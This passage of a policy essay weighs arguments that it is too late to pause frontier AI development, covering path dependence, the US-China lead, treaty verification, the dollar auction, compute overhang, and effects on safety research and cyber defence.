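Lock-in differs from escalation of commitment, which requires bad news. An organisation can become locked in through a long run of success, with no failure to justify. An AI laboratory that has spent ten years training ever larger language models might find it very hard to switch to another method. A six-month pause might be easier, because the laboratory's skills and software would keep much of their value, although some staff would leave and its chips would age.

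In *The Missing Link Between the Theory and Empirics of Path Dependence*, Jean-Philippe Vergne and Rodolphe Durand (2010) objected that researchers rarely prove path dependence. They defined it as a process that starts from contingent events, reinforces itself, and ends in lock-in unless something from outside disturbs it. A historical case study can seldom establish all of this, because nobody can observe what would have followed a different start. They recommended simulations, laboratory experiments and careful counterfactual analysis instead.

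When the same technologies compete in separate markets, comparing the results can sometimes help show whether luck decided the winner. VHS beat Beta in the United States, Europe and Japan, and Liebowitz and Margolis take this as a sign that luck did not decide the contest. The markets were not fully independent, since the same manufacturers competed in all of them, but a purely random outcome would probably have varied more between them. AI has only one world history, with no separate outcomes to compare, so claims about what an earlier pause would have done are harder to check.

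### Three kinds of constraint

A person who says it is too late to stop may be describing a fact nobody can undo, a difficulty people could reduce, or a situation that lasts only because everyone expects it to, and each calls for a different response.

Published knowledge is the clearest example of something nobody can undo. In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and no treaty could make the world's engineers forget it. That rules out a pause that relies on secrecy, but not one that limits large training runs, which need enormous numbers of chips as well as knowledge.

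Parties that face high switching costs can still agree to switch. *Path Dependence*, an article on the economic history site EH.net, explains that railways seldom change the width of their track unless neighbouring lines do too, so they have to coordinate as well as pay for the work. Yet in 1886 railways across the American South converted some 11,500 miles of track in about two days, after agreeing on a date and having crews prepare the track beforehand.

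An AI company that has committed to buying computing power for ten years faces a switching cost, because it would have to keep paying during a pause. It could reduce the loss by using the power to run existing models for customers. It could also negotiate a clause that suspends payments during a pause, but this would shift the loss to the supplier, so stopping would be easier for the company but not much cheaper overall.

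Some constraints consist mostly of expectations. Drivers keep to the left because they expect other drivers to, and no single driver can safely change the rule. Sweden switched all its drivers to the right overnight in 1967. David noted that a product may likewise win a market merely because buyers expect it to, and Arthur found that rational expectations can make lock-in worse.

wolajacy's fear that a pause would bring on an AI winter is partly of this kind. Suppose, with invented numbers, that restarting AI development after a pause needs many investors at once. Each investor who joins gains 3 if enough others join and loses 2 if too few do, while staying out brings nothing. An investor who puts the probability of enough others joining at *p* expects

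3*p* − 2(1 − *p*),

which is above zero only if *p* is more than 40 per cent. If investors are more pessimistic than that, they all stay out, and the winter arrives because they expected it. A government that promised to cover three-quarters of any loss would lower the threshold to about 14 per cent. If the promise then brought enough investors back, it would cost the government nothing.

Such a constraint still binds anyone acting alone, just as a bank run threatens even a depositor who knows the bank is sound. But it is a poor reason to call a pause by all developers impossible or harmful, because an agreement among them would change their expectations as well as their behaviour.

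### Constraints made by the people who plead them

The film producer who hid an overrun could still end up with a sound argument for finishing the film, but it matters whether the person who created a constraint is still maintaining it. The philosopher G. A. Cohen, in *Incentives, Inequality, and Community* (1992), imagined a kidnapper who argues that children should be with their parents, that this child will not be returned unless the parents pay, and that the parents should therefore pay. The argument may be good advice for the parents, but it does not justify the kidnapper's demand, because he could release the child. An AI company is in a similar position if it says its investors would never tolerate a pause while it keeps promising them there won't be one. A legislator may have to take the investors' expectations as given, but the company could start to change them.

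Authorities can penalise those responsible for a bad situation and decide separately what to do now. Regulators penalised LILCO's shareholders for the company's mismanagement at Shoreham, but the penalty did not settle whether anyone should run the plant. Similarly, if a government concluded that abruptly halting AI training would do more harm than continuing, it could let training continue while it worked to make a halt less harmful. It could also make the companies that had made a halt so harmful pay a penalty.

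Ignoring blame altogether would encourage more of the same behaviour. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, gave the example of houses on a flood plain. A government would prefer that nobody built there, but once the houses exist, it is worth building dams to protect them. Builders can foresee this, so they build. The government makes the best decision at each stage, but it still ends up with houses on the flood plain and has to pay for the dams.

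An AI company that expects governments to yield to any constraint has a similar reason to create one. Governments could weaken that incentive by acting first, for example by requiring a company, before it signs a ten-year contract for computing power, to show how it would survive a six-month halt. If the company signed anyway and later argued that the contract prevented it from halting, that might be true, but the company would bear the cost.

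## The argument that a rival would overtake

If the United States pauses AI development alone, China may overtake it. Amodei says "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He had given his reasons in September 2026, in a passage quoted in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026). He expects projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party to run the risk of misaligned AI that American companies are trying to prevent. Even if those projects avoided misalignment, he thinks China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

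Chris Brose of Anduril says there is "such a thing as losing a lead that is never recoverable", because better AI helps to build better AI. Thiessen contrasts this with the Cold War, when the United States could always close a missile gap by building missiles faster.

The full argument has four premises:

1. The rival is close enough to overtake during the pause.
2. A country that loses the lead cannot recover it.
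3. The rival would not stop too.
4. The rival's lead would be worse than the risk of going on.

If China is too far behind to catch up, or would also stop, the United States would lose little or none of its lead by pausing. If the United States lost the lead but could recover it, the harm would be temporary, though a temporary Chinese lead might still be dangerous.

### How far behind China is

Most estimates put China between four and nine months behind the United States. By mid-September 2026, a Mozilla report had put Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, four months behind the American frontier (Tom's Hardware, *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*). In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the gap might reach nine months. These figures compare publicly available models. American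 companies also have unreleased models, so their real lead may be longer.

Other estimates measure the gap in performance. According to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), Bloomberg Intelligence found that Chinese models trailed by 6 per cent in June, compared with an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. In October China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at about 3 per cent, though the Chinese state owns the newspaper. Such percentages are hard to convert into months. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn against using a single set of benchmarks to compare models from different periods, because every benchmark reflects the period in which it was made.

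China is much further behind in computing power. Hyams (2026), in *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism*, cites an estimate that Chinese companies own about 5 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment*, Anthropic cited a projection that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei would produce 4 per cent as much total computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent as much in 2027. Anthropic says Chinese companies stay so close by smuggling chips, renting American computing power in foreign data centres, and training their models on the outputs of American ones (distillation).

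If Anthropic is right, part of China's progress depends on America's. Therefore, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* that the current gap matters less than what it would become if the United States slowed down.

### How long a pause the lead allows

Suppose China is six months behind, meaning that at its present speed it would take six months to reach the current American level. The United States then pauses and China does not. Let *r* be China's speed during the pause as a fraction of its present speed. After a pause of *P* months, China has made *rP* months of progress, so it overtakes if *rP* is more than 6.

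| Length of American pause | China at full speed (*r* = 1) | China at half speed (*r* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | US ahead by 3 months | US ahead by 4.5 months |
| 6 months | Level | US ahead by 3 months |
| 12 months | China ahead by 6 months | Level |
| 24 months | China ahead by 18 months | China ahead by 6 months |

A country with a lead of *L* months can pause for *L*/*r* months before its rival catches up, where *r* is the rival's speed as a fraction of its full speed. If the lead is between four and nine months, the country can pause for four to nine months with China at full speed, or eight to eighteen months with China at half speed.

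Through distillation, a Chinese company could keep learning from the best American model during the pause until it caught up, but after that it would have no better model to copy. China might therefore catch up quickly but pull ahead slowly. Hyams argues that if the United States slows down, China probably will too. This is more plausible once China has caught up than before.

Pacing also uses up the lead. If the United States halves its speed and China keeps going at full speed, a six-month lead lasts a year. By then the United States has delayed its own progress by six months, the same delay a six-month pause would have caused. But if China could manage only half speed without American help, the United States could stay at half speed indefinitely without being caught.

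According to Bauschard, Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead. But Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) says that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. That is longer than any of the estimates of the lead, so his plan depends on China slowing down too. A People's Daily article, *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), quotes him as saying that restrictions on China could widen America's lead significantly over the next three to five years.

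Export controls are one way to lower *r*. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Hyams points out that the Trump administration reopened sales of Nvidia's AI chips to China while warning about the country. If an official supports those sales and then says that China is too close for a pause, the sales add to the danger the official is citing.

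### Whether a lost lead can be recovered

Suppose two countries' AI doubles in capability every six months, and one country is six months ahead, so its AI is always twice as capable as the other's. If AI then speeds up its own development until capability doubles every two months, and the other country is still six months behind, the gap is three doublings and the leader's AI is eight times as capable. Brose is therefore right that a lead of the same length could become much more important.

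However, the lead would be permanent only if the follower also couldn't speed up. Chinese companies have narrowed the gap with a small fraction of America's computing power. If American companies fell behind after a pause, they would have far more chips than their Chinese competitors and could download and learn from any models those competitors published. China's progress suggests that an American deficit would be easier to close than China's has been.

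The record may be a poor guide to the future, though. Amodei says AI began advancing drastically faster around the summer of 2026, mainly because it was getting better at building its next generation. A leader that had automated most of its research might pull ahead in a way nobody has yet observed. A lead that grew from four months in September to nine in November would fit Brose's theory, but the two figures come from different sources, and Ahmed also reports that export controls and a crackdown on distillation are putting pressure on Chinese laboratories.

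### Whether China would stop too

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met at the White House on 24 September 2026 to discuss AI security. The day before, Rapley (2026) suggested in *America and China are stuck in different AI races* that Xi might answer a request to slow down by saying that if Americans fear their AI is spinning out of control, they should act. The meeting did not produce a pause, but Amodei later welcomed White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

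A hotline could help build the trust that a limit would need, but it does not limit what anyone trains. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their own hotline in 1963 and signed their first agreements limiting nuclear arsenals nine years later, in 1972, a gap far longer than any estimate of America's lead in AI.

China's public reaction to Amodei's September essay was hostile. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance, according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator quoted by People's Daily, accused Amodei of contradicting himself by asking for China's cooperation while trying to widen America's lead over it.

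These were answers to a plan that would slow China more than the United States, so they are weak evidence of how China would respond to an equal pause. The US government had not shown much interest in one either. TechRadar reports that Trump said the United States was leading China and added, "I want to keep it that way."

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual deal. Export controls could therefore help secure an agreement if the United States offers to lift them, or hinder one if it insists on keeping them afterwards.

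Chinese leaders may also have their own reasons to slow AI down. Hyams reports that Chen Yixin, the head of China's Ministry of State Security, argued in September that AI threatens Communist Party rule and called for more control. China's rules on deepfakes and child protection are less relevant, since a government can regulate products strictly and still want its companies to build the most capable models.

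The AI Futures Project would test China's willingness by having the United States pause first and negotiate during the pause. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. Because America's lead is much shorter than that, he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. If the talks failed, the United States would resume development slowly and try to slow China down.

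One objection is that China would gain from dragging out the talks. If China kept working at full speed, three months of talks would use up half of a six-month American lead. A deadline would limit the loss, and the United States could tighten export controls during the talks. How much the lost three months would matter depends on what the lead could otherwise achieve. If Lifland is right that safety needs many years, a six-month lead would not be enough by itself.

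### An agreement to stop, and how to cheat on it

One agreement Lifland would like negotiators to pursue comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that campaigns against building superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt dangerous advances in AI, potentially for decades. People could keep using existing models.

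The agreement would ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, used about four times as many. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. Anyone with hardware more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Intelligence agencies and police would search for existing chips, and inspectors would check how their owners used them.

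Scher and colleagues also want to restrict research, because better methods let developers train an equally capable model with less computing power. They cite an estimate that the number of operations needed falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations today would take less than 10^22 in a little over four years, few enough for developers to train it without approval. Probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do such research, so governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers.

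China or the United States might still cheat. Suppose, with invented numbers, that both agree to stop while the United States is six months ahead. China then runs a secret project at a fifth of its normal speed, because it has to hide the chips and the staff. The project would need 30 months to reach the American level. If inspectors have a 5 per cent chance of discovering it each month, its chance of staying hidden for that long is

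0.95^30 ≈ 21 per cent.

With a 10 per cent chance of discovery each month, this falls to about 4 per cent. Inspections therefore help even if they often miss things, because they force the cheater to work slowly, which gives inspectors many chances to catch it. The United States would still be four months ahead if it discovered the project after ten months.

The example assumes that every month brings a new chance of discovery, but a project that stays hidden for the first year may be just as hard to find in the second. A government could also break the agreement openly and use its existing chips to race ahead. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this danger and say that destroying the chips and their supply chain might make such a breakout take a decade or more. They decided against it to preserve the safe uses of AI, and rely instead on inspections and enforcement, which could go beyond sanctions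 to disrupting a country's AI projects.

They also accept that the agreement would give up America's technological lead, and that the political will for it did not exist in 2025. If only the United States and China signed, another country would catch up in perhaps a couple of years, so they want the agreement to become global. Waiting would make the agreement harder to enforce, because more chips would spread around the world and governments might build secret facilities. Unlike Brose, they think the passing of time is a reason to stop sooner.

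### What a Chinese lead would mean

Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he objects that Amodei never explains what leading in AI means. One country could have the best model while the other uses AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. Military drones also need minerals, energy and factories, which a higher benchmark score does not supply. A lead is dangerous only if it lets one side do something the other cannot counter and lasts long enough for that side to use it.

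Bauschard also notices a tension in Amodei's essay, in which Amodei warns that advanced AI could escape human control but assumes that China's AI would obey the Chinese state. Amodei could reply that he is describing two possible outcomes, both bad. But if loss of control is the main danger, a careless American project also threatens everyone, and staying ahead of China does not remove that threat.

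An American lead has dangers as well. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that Beijing might move against Taiwan or attack American interests if it believed American companies were close to human-level AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in "The Free World Must Prevail," a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that a lead improves safety because countries in a close race have to abandon caution. That is a good reason to want a lead, but a lead improves safety only if the leader is willing to use some of it to slow down.

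A calculation shows what people need to disagree about. Scher and colleagues say that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10 per cent. Suppose that an American pause would cut this to 6 per cent but raise the chance of a dominant Chinese lead from 10 to 40 per cent. Count extinction as a harm of 100 and Chinese dominance as a harm of *h*. The pause then reduces expected harm if

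0.04 × 100 > 0.30 × *h*,

which holds when *h* is below about 13. Someone who thinks Chinese dominance would be a fifth as bad as extinction should reject this pause, while someone who thinks it would be a tenth as bad should accept it. If China is less careful than the United States, as Amodei believes, the pause would reduce the risk of extinction by less, and the threshold would be lower. A joint pause that worked would hardly raise the chance of Chinese dominance, so both people could support it.

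### The dollar auction

Two countries can keep racing even though each would prefer that both stopped. The economist Martin Shubik described a game with a similar structure in 1971. An auctioneer offers a dollar to the highest bidder, but the second-highest bidder must also pay their bid and gets nothing. Once two people have bid, each wants to avoid coming second, so the bidding can go well past a dollar.

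Suppose bids rise in steps of 5 cents. One bidder has offered *b* cents, and the other has just offered *b* + 5. Stopping now costs the first bidder *b*. Bidding *b* + 10 costs 10 cents more, but wins the 100 cents if the other gives up. If the probability of that is *q*, and the first bidder plans to stop if it doesn't happen, bidding again is better when

100*q* − (*b* + 10) > −*b*,

or whenever *q* is above 10 per cent. The *b* cancels out, so the calculation is the same whether the bidding has reached 20 cents or 5 dollars. Each bid can be reasonable while the two bidders together pay the auctioneer ten times what the dollar is worth.

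Game theorists disagree about whether it is rational to keep going. Lescanne (2011), in *Rationality and Escalation in Infinite Extensive Games*, says that most of them assume the bidders have limited money and conclude that both should give up at once. He analysed the game without that limit, using software that checks proofs, and found two stable outcomes. In each, one bidder always continues and the other always stops. If each bidder expects the other to stop, they escalate, and Lescanne considers this rational. His conclusion depends on each bidder keeping that expectation, but a sensible bidder would lower *q* each time the other raised, and real bidders eventually run out of money.

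The bidders are trapped because the loser has to pay and they have no agreement to stop, so neither bias nor path dependence is needed to explain the trap. They ignore their sunk costs, as economists recommend, and someone who took over a bidder's place halfway through would face the same choice. Earlier bids have not changed which option is better, since *b* drops out of the comparison. The bidders could escape at any point by agreeing to stop and share the dollar, even at 5 dollars, although stopping at 20 cents would have cost them less.

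Developers describe their own position in similar terms. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese company DeepSeek, expects AI to match or surpass his own specialist work within a year. According to Zhang's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (2026), Liu wrote that if he slowed down, other companies' models would end his career anyway, so he had "no choice" but to join the race. The auction is an imperfect comparison because the second-best AI company still has products to sell, so it loses less than the second-highest bidder in Shubik's game, but an AI race can also harm people who aren't competing in it.

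### Rivals who were not racing

A country can also enter a race that its rival has not joined. *Are you really in a race?*, an essay on an online forum, describes two cases. The first is the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb. German scientists had been the first to split a heavy atom's nucleus, and physicists such as Leó Szilárd feared that Hitler would get the bomb first. President Roosevelt approved the programme in October 1941. In June 1942 Germany decided against a similar effort, partly because its experts thought a bomb would take three or four years and the country needed the materials and workers elsewhere.

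The Americans carried on, spending 0.4 per cent of national income on the project in its peak year. Germany's surrender in May 1945 removed the original reason for the project, but the war with Japan had supplied another. In July, Szilárd and about 70 other scientists signed a petition recalling that the project's purpose had been defence against the Nazis. The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August.

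The second case is the missile gap. In the late 1950s the US Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred intercontinental missiles, perhaps as early as 1959. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. In 1961 a new intelligence estimate put the number at four, while the United States had about 40. By then the United States had rushed to build its own missiles, and the essay argues that this made the arms race more dangerous.

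These cases show that intelligent, well-informed people can be wrong about a race and that governments may act on the mistake. They do not show how often this happens, because the essay selected them for being mistakes. Governments have also underestimated their rivals. American officials expected the Soviet Union to take a decade to build an atomic bomb, but it tested one in 1949, four years after the war. The original decision to build the American bomb was not necessarily wrong either, since Roosevelt approved it before Germany had decided against building one.

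China can build advanced AI. According to Cain's *China has subverted the AI race* (2026), when the Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, evaluators ranked it third on a leading index, behind two American systems. But Germany and the Soviet Union could also have built more than they did, and the Americans were mainly wrong about what their rivals had chosen to do. It is similarly unclear whether China would race towards superintelligence during an American pause. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that limited resources and government policy have led Chinese developers to compete on other kinds of progress. The United States would therefore benefit from better intelligence about China's plans before deciding whether to pause or speed up.

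### What has changed since 2023

The change in China's position is the clearest one that could make this a "too late" argument. In early 2025, Amodei told ChinaTalk that three to five American companies had been able to build models at or near the frontier, and that one Chinese company had now joined them. By the summer of 2026, several Chinese companies had. If only American companies paused for six months, they would therefore be more likely to lose the lead now than in 2023.

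The chance of recovering a lost lead may also have changed, if AI has begun to speed up its own development. Brose's argument depends on this. But the speed-up does not by itself count against a pause, because it also makes continuing more dangerous. Amodei warns that self-improvement could outpace people's ability to understand and control AI.

There is much less evidence that China has become more reluctant to stop. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, and governments did not adopt it. Since then, the United States and China have at least begun to set up a hotline. China's government was already authoritarian in 2023, so Amodei's objection to an authoritarian lead is not new, though more capable AI would make such a lead more dangerous.

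Amodei says that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, and he compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models an almost endless gold mine of insight. If he is right, a month of extra time is worth more than it was in 2023, while a pause by the United States alone has become riskier. Both changes strengthen the case for an agreement with China, because it could provide that time without giving up the lead to a rival that kept going.

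## The argument that a pause would weaken safety and defence

A pause might make AI more dangerous even if every rival stopped too. Capabilities could jump when the pause ended. During the pause, safety researchers and the people who defend computer systems might lack the models they need. A badly run pause could also turn the public against a better one later. Critics made most of these arguments in 2023. Unless something has strengthened the arguments since, they don't support the claim that it is now too late to pause.

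### Overhang

An overhang is a stock of unused computing power or ideas that builds up during a pause and could produce a sudden jump in capability when the pause ends. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) describes a scenario in which computing power doubles every six months. If all developers stopped training more capable models for two years while chipmakers carried on, the developers would have 16 times as much computing power when they resumed. Researchers might also keep finding better methods during the pause. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that such improvements cut the computing power needed for a given result to a third each year, or a ninth over two years. The first training runs after the pause could then use the equivalent of 16 × 9 = 144 times as much computing power as the last ones before it.

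| What continues during a two-year pause | Increase in effective computing power |
|---|---|
| Chip production and research on methods | 144 times |
| Chip production only | 16 times |
| Research on methods only | 9 times |
| Neither | None |

Without a pause, developers would have had the same 144-fold increase by the same date, so an overhang does not make AI more capable than it would otherwise have been. The danger is that developers would go through two years of progress in a few months, with little time to notice and correct problems. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* raises the question of how much better two years of steady progress would be than two years of none followed by an instant jump. It also gives reason to doubt that developers would catch up completely, because each advance helps produce the next and a pause interrupts that process.

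Gan's equations suggest that AI capabilities would rise quickly after a pause, but not all at once. The equations cover the period from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually every intellectual task, which lasts 18 months at full speed. In the scenario, quadrupling the computing power used for research only doubles its speed. If all developers paused for a year at the start of this period, while chips accumulated and methods stood still, they would then need about 11 months instead of 18, so the pause would delay the end of the period by only about five months.

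A regulator could prevent research from speeding up after the pause by limiting the computing power companies use for it. Gan notes that computing power quadruples in a year, so a company that used half of its computing power for research before the pause could match that pace a year later with one eighth. It could use the rest for safety research or for customers. Limits would be politically difficult because every company would want to exceed its own, and a government that ended the pause under pressure might not set any.

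Whether chips would pile up during a pause depends on who would buy them. In a 2024 exchange on LessWrong, *Against argument from overhang risk*, one side argued that chip progress depends on demand from the leading AI laboratories. The other replied that people would still want chips to run existing models, and that the chipmakers had originally grown by selling graphics cards for video games. More recently, the forum user yams argued in *yams's shortform* that the overhang argument is almost indefensible, because AI progress has itself greatly sped up chip manufacturing, so continued development also adds to the stock of chips.

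Demand for existing AI products would keep many chip factories busy during a pause, but investors are also paying for models that do not exist yet, and a pause would make them more cautious. wolajacy's fear that a pause would cause an AI winter conflicts with the fear of an overhang, because investors who left and stayed away would not pay for 16 times as many chips. An opponent of a pause therefore cannot count both harms in full.

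Researchers also disagree about whether limiting computing power would slow the discovery of new methods. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that progress in methods depends on the computing power available for experiments. On that assumption, if computing power grows half as fast, the length of the tasks that AI can complete also grows half as fast. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) instead catalogued past innovations and calculated how many researchers could have discovered under various limits on computing power. It concluded that such limits alone would be unlikely to slow new methods dramatically. The limits that might slow them were 10 to 100 times lower than the computing power developers used to train frontier models in 2025. A pause that stopped only the largest training runs would therefore let new methods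 accumulate, which is one reason Scher and colleagues want to restrict research too.

There are few historical examples of an overhang. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* found no clear case. A follow-up on LessWrong, *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, reported a partial exception in the total tonnage of the US Navy between the world wars, and perhaps in that of the Italian navy, but not in those of the other great powers. The American case is the most relevant to AI because treaties limited warships in those years while American industry kept growing. But the country rebuilt its fleet for a world war, so the end of the treaties explains only part of the jump in tonnage. However, few technologies depend on an input that grows as quickly as computing power.

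An overhang can also cause trouble before a pause ends. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause agreed by two countries, one six months behind the other. At the start, the follower would need 12 months of secret work to catch up, because it would have less to learn from the leader as the gap closed. After two years of chip growth, it would need less than six months. Each country would therefore have to spend more on monitoring to detect cheating in time, and in the main example the agreement stops being worth its cost after about 19 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would last about 32 months. These figures rest on assumed costs and benefits, but they are a strong reason for a long agreement to limit chips as well as training.

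The overhang argument has probably weakened since 2023. Critics at the time contrasted a jump in capabilities after a pause with fairly steady progress without one. But AI now speeds up its own development, so progress without a pause may also come in jumps. The argument remains a good objection to a pause of several years that doesn't restrict chip production.

### Whether safety research needs newer models

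In 2023 opponents of a pause argued that it would leave safety researchers testing their ideas on GPT-4 or weaker models, which developers could already control fairly well. They pointed to the years before 2020, when researchers had no general-purpose AI to experiment on and produced theories that were of little use for the systems developers later built. But the lack of models may not have been the only reason. Alignment may be hard, in which case better models would not guarantee better results.

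The philosopher Nick Bostrom has since made a more careful version of the argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He expects a "safety windfall" once developers have built artificial general intelligence, or AGI (usually AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks, though he does not define it precisely). Researchers could then study the actual system instead of guessing from weaker ones, and use its abilities to speed up their own work. He imagines a few weeks or months of very rapid progress, about a year of fast progress, and then several years at about the earlier pace as the easier problems run out. After that, progress would be very slow.

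Bostrom's argument is for pausing later, when each month of pause would improve safety more. He does not claim that work on weaker models is useless. If Amodei is right about how much researchers can learn from current models, they would have enough to study during a pause of a year or two.

To estimate what such a pause might achieve, Gan starts with the AI Futures Project's figure of a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe if developers go at full speed. Safety researchers would have to cut the risk from the final model by a factor of about 57, or halve it nearly six times, to bring it down to roughly 1 per cent a month. Each halving would take 2.9 months if they used all of a company's computing power, so the work would take at least 17 months. If the company did this research first and then developed its models at the original pace, the chance of catastrophe over the whole period could fall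 to about 8 per cent.

However, the calculation assumes that a month of safety research achieves as much with the early models as with the strongest ones, which Bostrom doubts. Gan adds that nobody has measured how productive safety research is in these terms. If lessons from today's models do not carry over to much more capable ones, most of the danger could remain after the 17 months. For instance, testers get little practice at catching deception when they work with a model too weak to deceive them.

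The effect on safety research also depends on what a pause allows. In Gan's scenario, a company normally uses half of its computing power to make models more capable and 5 per cent for safety. If it moved the capability share to safety during a pause, safety researchers would have 11 times as much computing power and would learn a little over twice as fast. If it used that share to serve customers instead, the researchers would gain only time. A ban on all training would hold them back, because many safety experiments involve retraining a model. A well-designed pause would therefore have to permit that kind of training.

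This argument has weakened over time more than any of the others. Each new generation of models gives safety researchers more to work on if development stops, so being stuck with today's models would hinder their research less than being stuck with GPT-4 would have. The argument remains strong for people who think the most important problems will appear only in models that don't exist yet.

### Whether defenders need the newest models

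Capable AI models are already widespread, and criminals and hostile governments can use them. Opponents of a pause conclude that defenders need newer models to stay ahead. Bostrom similarly warns that a pause would leave the world exposed for longer to dangers from existing AI that more advanced AI might have helped to reduce.

A pause in training would leave existing models available. Security teams could keep using them to look for software flaws, and could improve their results with better tools and more computing power, though attackers could do the same. Recalling existing models, which is a different policy, would be much worse for defenders because law-abiding users would lose their copies while criminals kept theirs.

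A pause would deprive defenders of the next model, so it matters how much that model would help them. AI has become so good at finding software flaws that, in 2026, maintainers could not repair them as fast as they were reported. As an invented example, suppose a program has 1,200 flaws that today's models can find, and its maintainers repair 100 a month. During a pause, they would finish in a year. If a better model arrived after six months and could find another 1,200, 1,800 flaws would remain for attackers to find, and repairing them at the same rate would take another year and a half.

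A better model might also speed up repairs. If it let the maintainers repair 400 flaws a month, they would clear all 1,800 in four and a half months, sooner than with a pause. In this example, the new model has to triple the speed of repair for them to finish at the same time as they would with a pause. The argument for continuing therefore needs evidence that new models help people repair software at least as much as they help them find its flaws. Users also have to install each repair, and a better model does little to speed that up.

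Newer models may help even less against biological weapons. Bostrom notes that new medicines need long clinical trials and then more time to reach the whole world, so an attacker could benefit from a new model years before patients did. He thinks AI just short of AGI could make the world more dangerous, for example through new bioweapons and swarms of drones, and that this is a reason to keep any pause at that stage short. In his model, the effect is fairly modest even if the general death rate doubles.

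The argument is much stronger against a pause by one company or one country than against a pause by all developers. Defenders often depend on having better models than attackers can get. If American companies stopped while Chinese companies kept publishing models that anyone can download, American defenders would lose that advantage within months. If all developers paused, defenders would keep it.

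The argument about defence has grown stronger since 2023, unlike the one about safety research, because attackers can now obtain far more capable models. But this also makes it riskier to train still more capable models, since attackers will eventually obtain those too.

### How a pause could misfire

Bostrom lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm, but he gives no probabilities for them.

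If a pause comes too early, when nothing bad seems imminent, people may decide that it was pointless and refuse to support another when it would be useful. Someone who raises this objection cannot easily also say that it is too late to pause, because they are arguing that the right moment has not yet arrived.

Bostrom also worries that people who call for a pause will lose credibility if nobody listens and no catastrophe follows. The 2023 letter provides a small test of this, since neither a pause nor a catastrophe followed it. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement still attracted more than four times as many signatures, and the heads of several leading AI companies later supported some kind of slowdown. Other events more than offset any damage the failed warning did to the cause.

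Several items on the list describe a pause that fails to stop AI development. Developers might move to less careful countries or work in secret, and signatories to an agreement might cheat. A supporter could rightly answer that these failures don't show that a successful pause would be harmful. But a government can only choose to attempt a pause, so it has to weigh the chance that the attempt drives the most reckless projects out of sight. That chance depends on inspections and on whether rivals join.

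A pause with an exemption for national security could push AI work from companies into the armed forces. Bostrom expects that shift to bring more emphasis on destructive uses, less openness, and perhaps less competent safety work. It seems one of the most likely ways for a pause to fail, because governments rarely accept limits on their own militaries when they regulate companies. An agreement between countries could also cover military projects, but inspectors would need access to secret sites. Gan cites research by Coe and Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare partly because the openness needed to check compliance can threaten a country's security.

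Closing one of these gaps tends to widen another. Bostrom thinks a pause by a single leading developer is unlikely to become permanent, because it ends when a competitor catches up, but that may take only a few months. A government can impose a longer pause, but with a greater risk of pointless paperwork and of work moving to the military. A worldwide ban with effective inspections could prevent much of that, but it would be the hardest to end, because nobody would be left outside it to restart development.

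Enforcement could also become more intrusive over time. Bostrom fears that a strong system of control would push the world towards totalitarianism. Governments have restricted nuclear materials for decades without creating a world dictatorship, and large data centres are now about as hard to hide as nuclear plants. But as chips and methods improve, ever smaller machines will be able to train dangerous models. A pause that lasted until such models could run on ordinary consumer hardware would require governments to watch far more people than a two-year pause would.

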